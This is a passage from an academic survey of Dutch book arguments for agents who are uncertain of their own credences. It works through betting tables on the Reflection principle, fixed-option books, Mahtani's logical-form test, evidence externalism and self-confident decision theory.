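| low | 20 cents | 30 cents | dry-and-high |

One ticket can pay only if her credence is high, and the other only if it is low. In either case she buys only the ticket that can't pay, so she loses 25 cents whether or not it rains. The bookie offers the same two tickets in both cases, so he doesn't need to know anything about the weather or which row of the table she is in.

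The dry-and-high ticket exploits the failure that the test found in her low row. The rain-and-low ticket exploits the corresponding failure in her high row, where her credence that it will stay dry, given that her credence in rain is low, is only 0.4. With only one of the tickets, the bookie would make money in half of the worlds and break even in the others.

### Two tickets on the clock

After glimpsing the unmarked clock, the clock agent always gives credence 2/3 to the wrong answer about whether the hand is at an odd or even position. The bookie offers her two tickets for 60 cents each. One pays $1 if the position is odd, and the other pays $1 if it is even.

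If the hand is at 2, she values the odd ticket at about 67 cents and the even ticket at about 33, so she buys the odd one and loses 60 cents. If the hand is at 3, she buys the even ticket and loses 60 cents. At each of the remaining positions, she also buys the losing ticket and loses 60 cents.

Any price between about 34 and 66 cents would have the same effect. Someone who bought both tickets at 40 cents each would pay 80 cents and be certain to get $1 back. The clock agent turns down the winning ticket and buys the losing one for 40 cents.

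### Coherent bets in every world

Neither Jane nor the clock agent ever accepts a set of bets that is bound to lose. When Jane's credence in rain is high, she holds a single ticket, which would make her 75 cents if it rained and her credence were low. When the hand is at 2, the clock agent holds a ticket that would make her 40 cents if the hand were at 1 or 3. Lehman and Kemeny's proof rules out a sure loss for both agents, because all the bets that each accepts in a given world come from a single credence function.

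Jane can't collect the 75 cents because in the world where the ticket would win, she has different credences and doesn't buy it. The table below covers the ticket she buys when her credence is high. It shows what that ticket would pay in each world if she held it there, and what she actually makes.

| Gain or loss, in cents | Rain, high | Rain, low | Dry, high | Dry, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain-and-low ticket, if she always bought it | −25 | +75 | −25 | −25 |
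| Both tickets, each bought only when it looks good to her | −25 | −25 | −25 | −25 |

The agent calculates the ticket's value from the top row, which contains a win. The bookie profits from the bottom row, which combines her choices under two different credence functions, so the proof doesn't cover it. The same is true of the medical test, where the two credence functions belong to different times. Today the agent considers the protection worth buying, and after a good result she considers the ticket worth buying too.

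This is also why Jane isn't incoherent by a stricter standard. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* (Mahtani 2015) defends the view that an agent is incoherent only if her bets lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. When Jane's credence is high, she holds only the rain-and-low ticket, which wins if we reinterpret "it rains and Jane's credence is low" as a true claim.

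### Failing at one world and failing at every world

Isaacs and Levinstein say that an agent is open to a fixed-option Dutch book if she fails the test at some world. They define such a book as one that guarantees a loss in every world. A small change to the clock shows that these two statements conflict for an opaque agent who makes all her bets at one time.

Suppose the clock can also be in a thirteenth state, "stopped", in which it has no hand. The agent can always tell with certainty whether it has stopped. If it hasn't, she divides her credence among three positions as before. She still fails the test at all twelve positions, and the bookie's tickets still cost her 60 cents at each. But if the clock has stopped, she knows that neither ticket can pay, so she buys neither and loses nothing. No other set of bets could make her lose money in that state either, because she is certain of the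 truth about everything the bets concern and so never accepts one that will lose.

The preprint of *Decision Theory without Luminosity* leaves blank the name of the theorem behind the claim, as is common for anonymous review. It refers readers to Dorst and colleagues on fixed-option books, and their characterisation theorem is the closest match. However, that theorem concerns a change from one credence function to another. It assumes that the agent's credences today are known and the same in every world, and that only her later credences vary. If today's credences fail the test, the two-stage construction guarantees a loss in every world.

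We can apply that theorem to the new clock by giving someone the clock agent's credences for position 2 before she looks. She has these credences whatever state the clock is in, and she knows it. For 5 cents, the bookie sells her protection that pays 60 cents if the hand is at an even position. She has credence 1/3 in an even position, so she expects to gain 1/3 × 60 − 5 = 15 cents. After she glimpses the clock, he offers her the odd ticket for 60 cents, and she buys it only if the hand is at an even position.

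| Her gain or loss, in cents | Even position | Odd position | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the glimpse: protection, less the fee | +55 | −5 | −5 |
| After the glimpse: odd ticket at 60 | −60 | refuses | refuses |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

She loses 5 cents even if the clock has stopped, because she bought the protection before she looked. The original agent, by contrast, has the credences for position 2 only when the hand is at 2. If the clock has stopped, she knows the protection is worthless and won't buy it. An opaque agent's row at one world can't be treated as a known set of earlier credences, because she may not have that row at the other worlds where the bookie needs her to bet.

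The condition for a book therefore depends on when the agent bets and on what counts as a guaranteed loss.

| When she bets | What the bookie can guarantee | When he can do it |
|---|---|---|
| today with known credences, and again later | a loss in every world | today's credences fail the test |
| once, with opaque credences | a loss in every world | she fails the test at every world |
| once, with opaque credences | no gain in any world, and a loss in at least one | she fails the test at some world (sufficient) |

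In the middle case, the agent must fail the test at every world, by the same argument that shows trusting agents are protected. Suppose she passes at even one world. By her credences there, every bet she might be offered has an expected value of at least 0, given that she will accept it in exactly the worlds where it looks good to her. Her total payoff therefore can't be negative in every world.

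Failure at every world is also enough for a sure loss. The bookie can multiply the gains and losses from one set of bets by raising the stakes, and he can add them to those from another set. Suppose no such combination loses in every world. If there are finitely many worlds, then by a standard theorem about convex sets, some probability function gives every combination an expected value of at least 0. An agent with that function would totally trust the table. But Dorst and colleagues show that anyone who totally trusts a table must give credence only to worlds whose own rows pass the test. So if no row passes, no such function exists, and some combination of bets must lose in every world.

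The weaker guarantee in the last case follows in a similar way. If the bookie could never arrange for her to lose in some world without gaining in any, there would be a probability function that trusted the table and gave every world some credence. Every row would then have to pass. This version assumes that when she is indifferent about a bet, she does what suits the bookie. In their glossary, Dorst and colleagues define a fixed-option book in a similarly weak sense, requiring only that the agent be certain she won't gain and think she might lose. However, the book they construct produces a loss in every world.

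### How one failure spreads

In many tables, failing at one world means failing at all of them. A row can pass only if the row for every world it gives some credence to also passes, so a failure at one world carries over to any world whose row gives it some credence. Each of Jane's rows gives credence to all four worlds, so if one fails, they all do. On the original clock, the row for position 2 gives some credence to position 3, whose row gives some to position 4, and so on round the dial, so a failure at any position carries over to all the others. It doesn't carry over to the stopped clock, because that row gives no credence to any of the twelve positions.

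A bookie can use these links to extend a loss from one world to others. In the earlier table with three worlds, a small shift of credence in the row for *b* made it impossible to trust the whole table.

| If the actual world is | credence in *a* | credence in *b* | credence in *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 8/16 | 4/16 | 4/16 |
| *b* | 6/16 | 8/16 | 2/16 |
| *c* | 4/16 | 4/16 | 8/16 |

The gamble that showed that this table fails the test wins 5 in *a*, loses 1 in *b* and loses 10 in *c*. She accepts it only in *b*, so on its own it costs her nothing in *a* or *c*. The bookie therefore offers it at eleven times the stakes, along with a second gamble that loses 1 in *a*, wins 10 in *b* and loses 1 in *c*. She accepts the second gamble in every state, because its expected value to her is 1.75 in *a* and *c* and 4.5 in *b*.

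| Her gain or loss | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 55 in *a*, loses 11 in *b*, loses 110 in *c* | refuses | −11 | refuses |
| Loses 1 in *a*, wins 10 in *b*, loses 1 in *c* | −1 | +10 | −1 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In *a* and *c*, she takes the added gamble because she might be in *b*, where it would win her 10. But in *b* she also accepts the larger gamble, which costs her 11. Her mistake in *b* thus lets the bookie take money from her in worlds where she doesn't make that mistake.

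No set of bets can make the agent with the thirteen-state clock lose in every world, but she can lose in twelve of the thirteen. When the hand is at 2, she is certain that the clock hasn't stopped, and betting by her credences loses her 60 cents in every world she still thinks possible.

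## Deciding which betting arrangements are a fair test of rationality

In the last section, the bookie had to choose all his offers in advance. No fixed set of offers can harm the coin agent, but a bookie who can react to what she does can exploit her. Whether this counts against her depends on what we think a bookie may fairly know and do.

### What the bookie may know

The usual rule is that the bookie may not know more than the agent does. Zollman and Dorst think this rule is too strict in one way and too lax in another. A fair book must produce a loss that the agent was in a position to foresee. Suppose the agent is looking at a coin that has landed heads, but her credence in heads is still 0.5. The bookie should be allowed to look too, because she is at fault for ignoring her evidence. He should therefore have the same evidence as she does, whether or not she uses it. But if she can't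 solve a very hard computing problem, and we don't think that makes her irrational, he shouldn't be able to solve it either.

What he knows about her credences must also be limited. In an example from Mahtani, someone's credence that a cricket match will be cancelled rises from 0.5 to 0.75 during the morning, perhaps because storm clouds have gathered. If the bookie knew early on that this would happen, he could buy a £1 ticket on cancellation from her for 50p and sell it back to her at lunchtime for 75p. She would lose 25p just for responding sensibly to the weather. So he may know her current credences and how she would respond to each thing she might learn, but not which of these things she will learn.

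These rules are hard to apply to an agent who doesn't know her own credences. If the bookie knows them and she doesn't, he can profit by betting with her on what they are, as in Uchii's argument. If he doesn't know them, he can't be sure of exploiting even someone with credence 0.75 in both heads and tails. Her answers to his offers are also evidence about her credences, which either she or the bookie might use.

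Zollman and Dorst try three betting arrangements on the coin agent and the unstable agent. Both agents have credence 0.5 in heads today and will keep that credence tomorrow unless they notice that the coin has landed heads. If they keep it, only the unstable agent will know what her credence is, because she will then consider possible a third world, which she rules out today, where the coin lands heads and she doesn't notice.

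### When the agent posts prices

In the first arrangement, the agent posts a price for a ticket on each claim, which pays $1 if the claim is true. The price must equal her credence in the claim, and the bookie can buy or sell tickets at that price.

Today he buys one ticket on heads from her for 50 cents. Tomorrow, if her price for heads is $1, he does nothing. If it is still 50 cents, he sells her two tickets on heads.

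| Her gain or loss, in dollars | Heads, notices | Tails | Heads, doesn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today: sells one ticket | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Tomorrow: buys two tickets | no trade | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Pays out on the ticket she sold | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Collects on the tickets she bought | 0 | 0 | +2.00 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |

The first two columns apply to both agents, so each loses 50 cents. The last column applies only to the unstable agent. She would gain 50 cents in that world, but today she is certain that it isn't the actual world, so by her present credences she is sure to lose.

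The bookie can work out from the coin agent's price how the coin landed, so he doesn't need to see it. The coin agent can do the same. When she is about to post 50 cents, she can reason that she would have posted $1 if the coin had landed heads, so it must have landed tails. She then posts a price of zero, which leaves the bookie with no profitable trade and her 50 cents ahead. The unstable agent learns nothing from her own price, because she already knows that her credence is 0.5 and she would post the same price in the third world.

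The coin agent learns what her credence was, and she should be as free to use this information as the bookie is. This makes her different from the agent who cheats by dividing her credences by their sum only when a bookie is in the room, because that agent learns nothing before she changes her prices. One could also object that the arrangement favours introspective agents from the start, since the agent has to name an exact price and can't answer "I don't know".

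### When the bookie reacts to her answers

In the second arrangement, the bookie names the prices, and she accepts any bet whose expected value is at least zero. He may decide what to offer next after hearing her answer.

Today he buys ten tickets on heads from her for $5. Tomorrow he offers to sell one of them back for 99 cents. If she accepts, he stops. If she refuses, he offers her twenty tickets, the ten he bought and ten new ones, for $10.

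| Her gain or loss, in dollars | Heads, notices | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Today: sells ten tickets | +5.00 | +5.00 |
| Tomorrow: offered one ticket for 99 cents | −0.99 | refuses |
| Tomorrow: offered twenty tickets for $10 | no offer | −10.00 |
| Pays out on the tickets the bookie still holds | −9.00 | 0 |
| Total | −4.99 | −5.00 |

The unstable agent can't avoid this loss either, but the coin agent can if she thinks about her refusal. She would have paid 99 cents if the coin had landed heads, so once she has refused, she knows it landed tails. She then turns down the twenty tickets and keeps the $5.

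### When the bookie fixes his offers in advance

In the third arrangement, the bookie must decide today what he will offer on both days, whatever she answers. The unstable agent still loses.

| Her gain or loss, in dollars | Heads, notices | Heads, doesn't notice | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's bet | −1 | −100 | +2 |
| Tomorrow's bet | 0 | +7 | −3 |
| Total | −1 | −93 | −1 |

She accepts today's bet because she gives no credence to the world where it would cost her $100, so its expected value is 0.5 × −1 + 0.5 × 2 = $0.50. Tomorrow, unless she has noticed heads, she will divide her credence equally between the last two columns, so the second bet will have an expected value of 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 3 = $2. If she has noticed heads, she will break even on the second bet and so accept it too. She loses at least $1 in every world, including the one she rules out today.

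The coin agent totally trusts her later expectations, so fixed offers can't guarantee her a loss. Her results in the other two arrangements depend on whether she learns from her own answers.

| Arrangement | Unstable agent | Coin agent who ignores her own answers | Coin agent who learns from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| She posts prices | loses $0.50 | loses $0.50 | no sure loss |
| The bookie reacts to her answers | loses $4.99 or $5 | loses $4.99 or $5 | no sure loss |
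| The bookie fixes his offers | loses at least $1 | no sure loss | no sure loss |

The coin agent faces a sure loss only if the bookie learns from her answers and she doesn't. The loss seems to be her own fault if she could have learned from them too, but if she couldn't, the bookie has an unfair advantage. Zollman and Dorst don't decide whether fixing the offers in advance is the right way to remove this advantage, because doing so might leave the bookie knowing less than the agent.

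### Learning one's credences by acting

This gives a defender of Reflection a strong reply to the coin agent. If she knows that she acts reliably on her credences and learns from what she does, her credence in heads will fall to 0 as soon as she refuses the 99-cent ticket. Today she expects her final credence in heads to be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so she satisfies Reflection with respect to that final credence. She violates Reflection only with respect to an earlier credence, which she will lose as soon as she acts on it. If she doesn't learn from her acts, a bookie who learns from them can exploit her.

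However, the violation can last longer than this suggests, because an act reveals her credence only if a different credence would have led her to act differently. Suppose someone offers her a bet that wins $2 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Tomorrow she will accept it however the coin has landed, so accepting it will teach her nothing. If the coin has landed tails, she will lose $1 that she could have saved by working out her own credence. She could go on accepting such bets indefinitely without learning her credence.

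But she could find out at any time by asking herself to name her credence, with a reward for accuracy. Zollman and Dorst aren't sure how much we should blame her if she doesn't. If asking herself is like using a brain scanner, she has only passed up a chance to get more evidence. If it is like drawing an obvious conclusion from what she already believes, we can criticise her for not doing it.

She might also be unable to learn from her acts, and then her remaining ways of satisfying Reflection are worse than violating it. She could ignore the bell and stay at 0.5 whatever happens, but then she would turn down an 80-cent ticket on heads even after the bell had rung and the ticket was certain to win. Or she could raise her credence today to match the 0.75 she expects to have tomorrow, but if she still won't update on tails, her expectation then rises to 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375. Her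 credence today can match her expectation only if she is already certain how an untossed fair coin will land. Since both remedies are so bad, a bookie's ability to exploit her doesn't show that she has chosen badly.

### Noise between credence and action

We could stipulate that neither the agent nor the bookie can learn anything from her acts. Opacity would then survive those acts, and we would be justified in making the bookie fix his offers in advance. But most people can learn from their own behaviour at least as well as from other people's. Zollman and Dorst concede that defending violations of Reflection in this way comes uncomfortably close to excusing them only for agents who can't satisfy it.

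They prefer to assume random noise between what she thinks and what she does. In one model, her mind adds a random error to her credence each time she acts, and she chooses by the result. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the coin agent has just refused a ticket on heads at 99 cents. With a credence of 0.5, she would almost always refuse it. But she would also refuse it about 46 per cent of the time if she were certain of heads, because a small negative error would take the result below 0.99. So if her credence in tails was 0.5, her refusal should raise it only to about 0.68. She would learn much more by refusing a ticket at 80 cents. Someone certain of heads would do that only about 2 per cent of the time, so her credence in tails should rise to about 0.98.

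The sampling model, in which she acts on a few samples drawn in proportion to her credence, protects the coin agent less well. If she were certain of heads, every sample would come up heads, so a single tails sample proves that she isn't. If the coin has landed tails and she draws five samples, there is a 31 in 32 chance that at least one will be tails, and she can then work out how the coin landed if she can see the samples. The model protects Jane better, because she can get any mixture of samples with either of her possible credences.

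Even Jane would eventually find out what her credence is. If she drew 100 samples and 60 came up "rain", that result would be about 3,300 times (1.5²⁰) as likely if her credence were 0.6 as if it were 0.4. So this kind of noise only delays her finding out, unless she rarely acts on the credence, forgets what she did, or changes her mind before she has acted often enough.

Noise also means the bookie can no longer guarantee a profit. If the coin lands heads, the coin agent might refuse the 99-cent ticket because of a random error. The bookie would then conclude that the coin had landed tails and sell her twenty tickets for $10, leaving her $5 ahead.

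But noise protects plainly incoherent agents in the same way. Someone with credence 0.75 in both heads and tails will buy each of the two tickets at 75 cents only about half of the time. Sometimes she will buy only one, which could win her 25 cents. If the errors are independent and the coin is fair, she loses 25 cents on average, but she isn't certain to lose. If incoherence requires a sure loss, we can no longer call her incoherent.

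Zollman and Dorst suggest looking at the agent's underlying credences and asking how she would bet without the noise. We then have to decide what she and the bookie can learn from her bets. If both know that there is no noise, they can again infer her credences from her acts. If the bookie knows nothing about her credences, he can't plan a book even against the agent who has credence 0.75 in both heads and tails. Zollman and Dorst consider a compromise in which both know her first-day credences and that she will act on them, but neither learns anything about her later ones. This permits exactly the fixed-option books, though they admit that the conditions might look chosen to get that result.

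In their December 2025 journal article, Zollman and Dorst find it easier to drop the bookie, ignore the noise and ask whether an agent values her later credences. The coin agent does, but the unstable agent doesn't. The article leaves open whether a bookie who knew no more about the noise than the agent does could exploit someone like the coin agent.

### Losing money whatever the words mean

Mahtani tries to solve the problem by changing what counts as a guaranteed loss. Someone who believes that all pencils are fish is badly mistaken, but the sentence "all pencils are fish" would be true if "pencils" meant cats and "fish" meant mammals. If she also believes that some pencil is not a fish, no change in the meanings of those words could make both beliefs true. Mahtani says that only the person with both beliefs is incoherent, and she applies the same idea to betting. On this view, a set of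 bets reveals incoherence only if it loses money whatever the non-logical words in the bets mean.

Someone who pays 75 cents each for tickets on "the coin lands heads" and "the coin doesn't land heads" fails this test, because exactly one of those sentences is true on any interpretation. In Uchii's bet, Jane sells a ticket that pays if the sentence "Jane's credence in rain is 0.6" is true. This bet doesn't show that she is incoherent, because if "credence" meant half of what we call credence, the sentence would be false and she would keep the money.

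Van Fraassen's bets against the car buyer fail to show incoherence for a similar reason. In the evening, the bookie sells her the ticket for 80 cents if he sees that her credence is 0.8. But the morning sale stands only if the sentence "her credence is 0.8" is true. Suppose her credence is 0.8 but we interpret the sentence so that it is false. Then the morning sale is cancelled and she loses 15 cents on the side bet. If the car lasts, she makes 20 cents on the evening ticket and ends up 5 cents ahead.

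Mahtani thinks Lewis's argument for conditionalising may survive, because its bets depend on what the agent learns and none is about her credences. Mahtani leaves the matter open, partly because the rule of conditionalising seems to forbid forgetting, and someone who has forgotten what she ate a year ago may violate it without seeming incoherent.

However, the bookie can repair van Fraassen's bets if he knows that the car buyer will be certain of her credence in the evening. He offers her the evening ticket whatever her credence is, but cancels the sale unless "her credence is 0.8" is true. If her credence is 0.8, she is certain that the sale will stand and thinks it fair. If it isn't, she is certain that the sale will be cancelled and has nothing to lose by agreeing. Both sales now depend on the same sentence, so she loses 15 cents whatever the words mean. People who violate Reflection therefore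 can't use Mahtani's test as an excuse when they are sure to know their later credences.

It also gives the same results for our two agents as fixed offers do. The unstable agent accepts both fixed bets in every world, and together they lose money whether the coin lands heads and she notices, lands heads and she doesn't notice, or doesn't land heads. The coin agent's losses when she posts prices don't show incoherence, because if she posts a price of 50 cents and we interpret "the coin lands heads" as true, she makes 50 cents.

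In *Dutch Books and Logical Form* (2021), Pust objects that Mahtani's test misses too many faults. Suppose someone is more confident that "Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Cath" than that "Ann is taller than Cath". She seems as incoherent as anyone who breaks the laws of probability. But a bookie who knew only the logical form of her beliefs couldn't exploit her, because "taller than" isn't a logical term. We can't fix this by requiring certainty about every necessary truth, since a rational person may doubt that water is H₂O. Pust thinks a Dutch book should reveal faults that one can detect without any information about the world beyond the agent's credences.

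Pust also questions whether Mahtani's test excuses an agent who is unsure of her own credences. Some logics treat "my", "now" and "credence" as logical terms. If we accept them, the logical form of "my credence now in L is 0.75" shows that it is about her credence in L, whatever L means. A bookie who can see her credence in L can then tell whether the sentence is true and bet against her if she isn't certain of it. Pust argues that this restores the betting arguments for both introspection and Reflection.

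The example about heights is the stronger objection, because it doesn't depend on which terms count as logical. If the other objection succeeds, Mahtani can't use logical form to dismiss Uchii's bet, but Roush's criticism of that bet still applies. The bet guarantees a loss only if we hold fixed the fact that the agent is betting on.

### Evidence she can't be sure she has

An agent may also be unsure what she has learned. Some philosophers, called evidence externalists, think her evidence can include facts about the outside world. On this view, someone who sees a red wall may have the evidence that the wall is red, while someone looking at a white wall under red light has different evidence but can't tell the difference.

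Nilanjan Das argues that if externalism is true, a bookie can exploit people who conditionalise, as the standard rule for updating requires. The argument, set out in an abstract from the Jowett Society (2018), a philosophy society at Oxford, defines a Dutch book broadly, as a series of bets that might lose the agent money and can't make her any. A plan for updating is immune to such books if and only if it is both transparent and reflective. If it is transparent, then roughly, she will be certain exactly what her evidence is. If it is reflective, she can't conduct an inquiry that she already knows will make her more confident of some claim. If externalism is true, a plan to conditionalise can violate either condition.

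The coin agent might be an example. Suppose the bell's ring gives her evidence of heads and its silence gives her no evidence. She conditionalises perfectly, since she becomes certain of heads after a ring and changes nothing after silence. But her plan isn't transparent, because after silence she isn't certain that she has received no evidence. A bookie who knows that the bell hasn't rung can sell her two tickets on heads, as he did when she posted prices. If Das's result covers her, the bookie must be free to vary his offers with what she has learned, because fixed offers can't exploit her.

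The coin agent also violates an assumption behind the usual betting arguments for conditionalising. Gallow points out in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that their theorems assume an agent who might learn a claim can't instead learn something else consistent with it. The coin agent might learn that the coin landed heads or might learn nothing, and learning nothing is consistent with heads.

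Das takes the conflict with externalism as a reason to doubt that such books can justify any plan for updating. *Just As Planned* attributes the conflict to a mistake about what it takes to plan coherently, and gives two other arguments for conditionalising that let an agent be unsure of her evidence. Horowitz (2025) argues in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring* that conditionalising is a bad plan by the standards we normally apply to plans, but a good disposition to have. The coin agent's case suggests why the difference might matter. If silence is evidence of tails, conditionalising requires her to become certain of tails when the bell doesn't ring. She can't carry out a plan to do that if she never notices the silence, though she could be disposed to react to it without noticing.

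### Choosing what "guaranteed" means

Mahtani later gave up on using Dutch books to establish rules of rationality. In *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems*, she argues that they depend on what a "guaranteed" loss means, and that there are too many possible meanings. If it means a loss in every metaphysically possible world, a rational person must be certain that George Orwell is Eric Blair, since they are the same man in every possible world. If it means a loss in every world where the agent has her actual credences, a rational agent must know what her credences are. If it means a loss in the actual world alone, anyone who isn't certain of every truth is open to a Dutch book.

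If a guaranteed loss in any one of these senses makes someone irrational, nearly everyone is irrational, but if it takes a guaranteed loss in all of them, perhaps nobody is. We could pick a sense in which only people who already seem irrational face a guaranteed loss, but then we couldn't use the result to persuade anyone who disagreed that those people are irrational. Mahtani concludes that Dutch books can't justify any principle of rationality, including the laws of probability.

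Someone who rejects Reflection can use this argument against van Fraassen, but can't also treat the coin agent's immunity to fixed offers as proof that the agent is rational. Asking whether the agent values her later credences avoids part of the problem, because the answer depends on what she expects and doesn't require a guaranteed loss. This test doesn't settle whether an agent who expects to choose badly using her later credences is irrational or has just noticed a fault she can't correct.

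## Changing how the agent decides or updates so that she cannot be exploited

An agent who discovers that a bookie can exploit her could change how she forms her credences, an option Zollman and Dorst consider for the coin agent. She could instead keep her credences and change the rule that turns them into choices, as Isaacs and Levinstein do for Jane.

### The coin agent's four options

The coin agent has credence 0.5 in heads today but expects to have 0.75 tomorrow, because she will notice heads and miss tails. Zollman and Dorst describe four things she could do about this. She could accept that she violates Reflection and carry on. She could train herself to infer, whenever she isn't certain of heads, that the coin must have landed tails. She could ignore the bell and stay at 0.5 however the coin lands. Or she could change her credence today.

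Changing today's credence doesn't work, because her expected credence tomorrow changes with it. If she raises today's to 0.75, tomorrow's rises to 0.9375, and if she then moves to 0.9375, tomorrow's rises to about 0.996. In general, if her credence today is p, she expects it to be p + p(1 − p) tomorrow. The difference, p(1 − p), is zero only if p is 0 or 1, and neither is a sensible credence about a fair coin.

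The other three options leave today's credence at 0.5, so we can compare them by what she now expects to gain from each. Suppose that tomorrow someone will offer her a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Her expected gains, in cents, are these:

| Price of the ticket | Accepts the violation | Infers tails | Ignores the bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Inferring tails is best, because she then buys the ticket only when it will win. If she can't make that inference, she does better to listen to the bell and violate Reflection than to ignore the bell. If the coin lands tails, her credence is 0.5 whether or not she listens, so she makes the same choices. If it lands heads, she knows this only if she has listened. So listening never leaves her worse off, whatever she is deciding. Zollman and Dorst think an agent normally satisfies Reflection as a result of responding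 well to her evidence, and that she gains nothing by throwing evidence away to satisfy it.

This comparison assumes that the offers don't depend on her answers. If she listens to the bell but doesn't learn from her own prices, a bookie who does learn from them can take 50 cents from her. He can't do this if she always stays at 0.5. An agent who expected to meet such a bookie could have a reason to ignore the bell, but for most of us useful information is more common than such bookies.

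### A bet that Jane cannot win

Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she is 50% confident of each. Suppose her credence is actually 0.6, and someone offers her a bet that pays her $2 if her credence is not 0.6 and loses her $1 if it is. The bet's expected value is 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so she should accept it according to expected-utility theory. If she does, she loses $1.

Jane could not have won her bet with the credences she has. By contrast, someone with credence 0.5 in rain might lose $1 on a bet that wins $2 if it stays dry, but she would have won with the same credences on a dry day.

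Isaacs and Levinstein think a rational bet must have some way to win. They call an agent's credences, utilities and available acts together her decision situation. Under their principle Anti-Futility, a rational agent will not choose A over B if, given her actual decision situation, A is bound to turn out worse. This is stronger than ordinary dominance reasoning, which rules out A only if B is better in every possible world. For Anti-Futility, it is enough that B is better in every world where she has her actual decision situation.

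Roush's criticism of Uchii's bet applies here too, because Jane is sure to lose only if we hold fixed the credence she is betting on. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that the weather, unlike her credences, can vary while her decision situation stays the same. Any theory of choice already uses her credences to calculate what she should do. Here those credences also determine that she will lose the bet, but standard theory doesn't take this into account.

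This is a good reason to look for a theory that does use it, but a weaker reason to call Jane irrational for accepting the bet, since she could not have known she would lose.

### Choosing by conditional credences

Self-confident decision theory ranks acts by the agent's credences conditional on her actual decision situation. Let c be the credence function she actually has and u(a, w) the utility she assigns to act a in world w. Let D be her decision situation, whatever it is, and d the one she is actually in. Standard theory recommends the available act with the highest value of

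Σ c(w) × u(a, w)

where the sum is over all the worlds w. Self-confident theory recommends the act with the highest value of

Σ c(w | D = d) × u(a, w)

To find the conditional credences, we take her row of the credence table, drop every world where her decision situation differs, and scale up the remaining credences so that they add up to 1. If only her credences vary from world to world, the result is the informed version of the row, which we used earlier to test for total trust. Her actual credences, utilities and acts determine these conditional credences, and the theory uses them to rank her acts whether or not she knows what they are.

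When Jane's credence in rain is high, her row gives 0.3 to rain-high and 0.2 to dry-high, which become 0.6 and 0.4 after she drops the two low worlds and scales up. If the bookie now offers her the two 25-cent tickets that guaranteed her a loss before, she values the rain-and-low ticket at nothing and the dry-and-high ticket at 40 cents, so she buys only the latter. When her credence is low, her conditional credences are 0.4 for rain-low and 0.6 for dry-low, and she buys only the rain-and-low ticket. In both cases she does the opposite of what she did before.

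| Jane's gain or loss, in cents | Rain, high | Rain, low | Dry, high | Dry, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard theory | −25 | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| Self-confident theory | −25 | +75 | +75 | −25 |

She can still lose 25 cents, but in either decision situation she has a 40 per cent chance of winning 75 cents. She values bets on the weather alone as before. Conditional on her having credence 0.6 in rain, her credence in rain is still 0.6, so she will pay up to 60 cents for an ordinary rain ticket. The two theories can disagree only about bets whose outcome is connected with her decision situation.

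The clock agent's behaviour changes more. Each position of the hand gives her a different row, so when we drop the worlds where her decision situation is different, only the true position is left. With the hand at 2, her credence that it is at 2 is 1/3, but she bets as though she were certain of it. If the odd and even tickets cost 60 cents each, she now buys the even one and gains 40 cents, instead of buying the odd one and losing 60 as she did before.

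If the coin agent's coin lands tails, she too bets as though she were certain of the truth, but her credence in heads stays at 0.5. Isaacs and Levinstein compare their theory with Miriam Schoenfield's 2017 argument that the most accurate policy, on learning a claim, is to conditionalise on having learned it. Under that policy, the coin agent would conditionalise on having learned nothing and become certain of tails. The self-confident coin agent makes the same choices without becoming certain.

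No set of bets offered all at once can guarantee a self-confident agent a loss. She accepts the same bets in every world that shares her actual decision situation. Each bet has an expected value of at least zero by her credences conditional on that situation, so their total does too. The total therefore can't be negative in all of those worlds. This is Lehman and Kemeny's proof applied to one decision situation at a time.

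The theory does not protect an agent who knows her credences but will judge her evidence badly. The agent who overreacts to a good test result will know that her credence is 0.9, so conditioning on that fact changes nothing. She will still pay 80 cents for a ticket that she now thinks will be worth 60, and a bookie can still sell her protection against doing so. The theory does not help the unstable agent either, because she always knows her own credences. Both agents need to correct their opinions or bind themselves in advance.

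The formula also requires her to give her actual decision situation a credence above zero. If the defence attorney were certain that he wasn't confident of his client's guilt, his credences conditional on being confident of it would be undefined. An agent who spreads her credence smoothly over every number between 0.4 and 0.6 has the same problem, because each exact number gets credence zero. She would need a more refined definition of conditional credence.

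### What Good's theorem supports

Isaacs and Levinstein argue that an agent who follows standard theory should expect self-confident theory to serve her better. Exactly one of her possible decision situations is actual. By Good's theorem, any fixed credence function therefore assigns at least as high an expected value to choosing with that function conditional on the actual situation as to choosing with the function itself. For example, by Jane's high row, buying whichever of the same two tickets looks better has an expected gain of 5 cents. Conditioning the row on her actual decision situation before choosing raises the expected gain to 25 cents, because she would buy the dry-and-high ticket if she is high and the rain-and-low ticket if she is low.

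But the theorem covers only one fixed function. Going by her actual credences, Jane need not expect the same improvement from conditioning "my credences, whatever they are". The two can differ for a variant of Jane who has credence 0.5 in rain when high and 0.4 when low.

| If her credence in rain is | rain-high | rain-low | dry-high | dry-low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (high) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
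| 0.4 (low) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Given that she is high, rain is 90 per cent likely according to the high row and 40 per cent likely according to the low row. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 60 cents. Under standard theory, she refuses it in both decision situations. Under self-confident theory, she buys it if she is high and refuses it if she is low. This policy has an expected gain of 0.5 × (90 − 60) = 15 cents according to the high row, but an expected loss of 0.5 × (60 − 40) = 10 cents according to the low row.

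So if she is low, she has no reason to want to follow self-confident theory whatever her credences turn out to be. In her actual situation, the theory conditions the low row on the truth. She would endorse doing that, but she doesn't know that the low row is hers.

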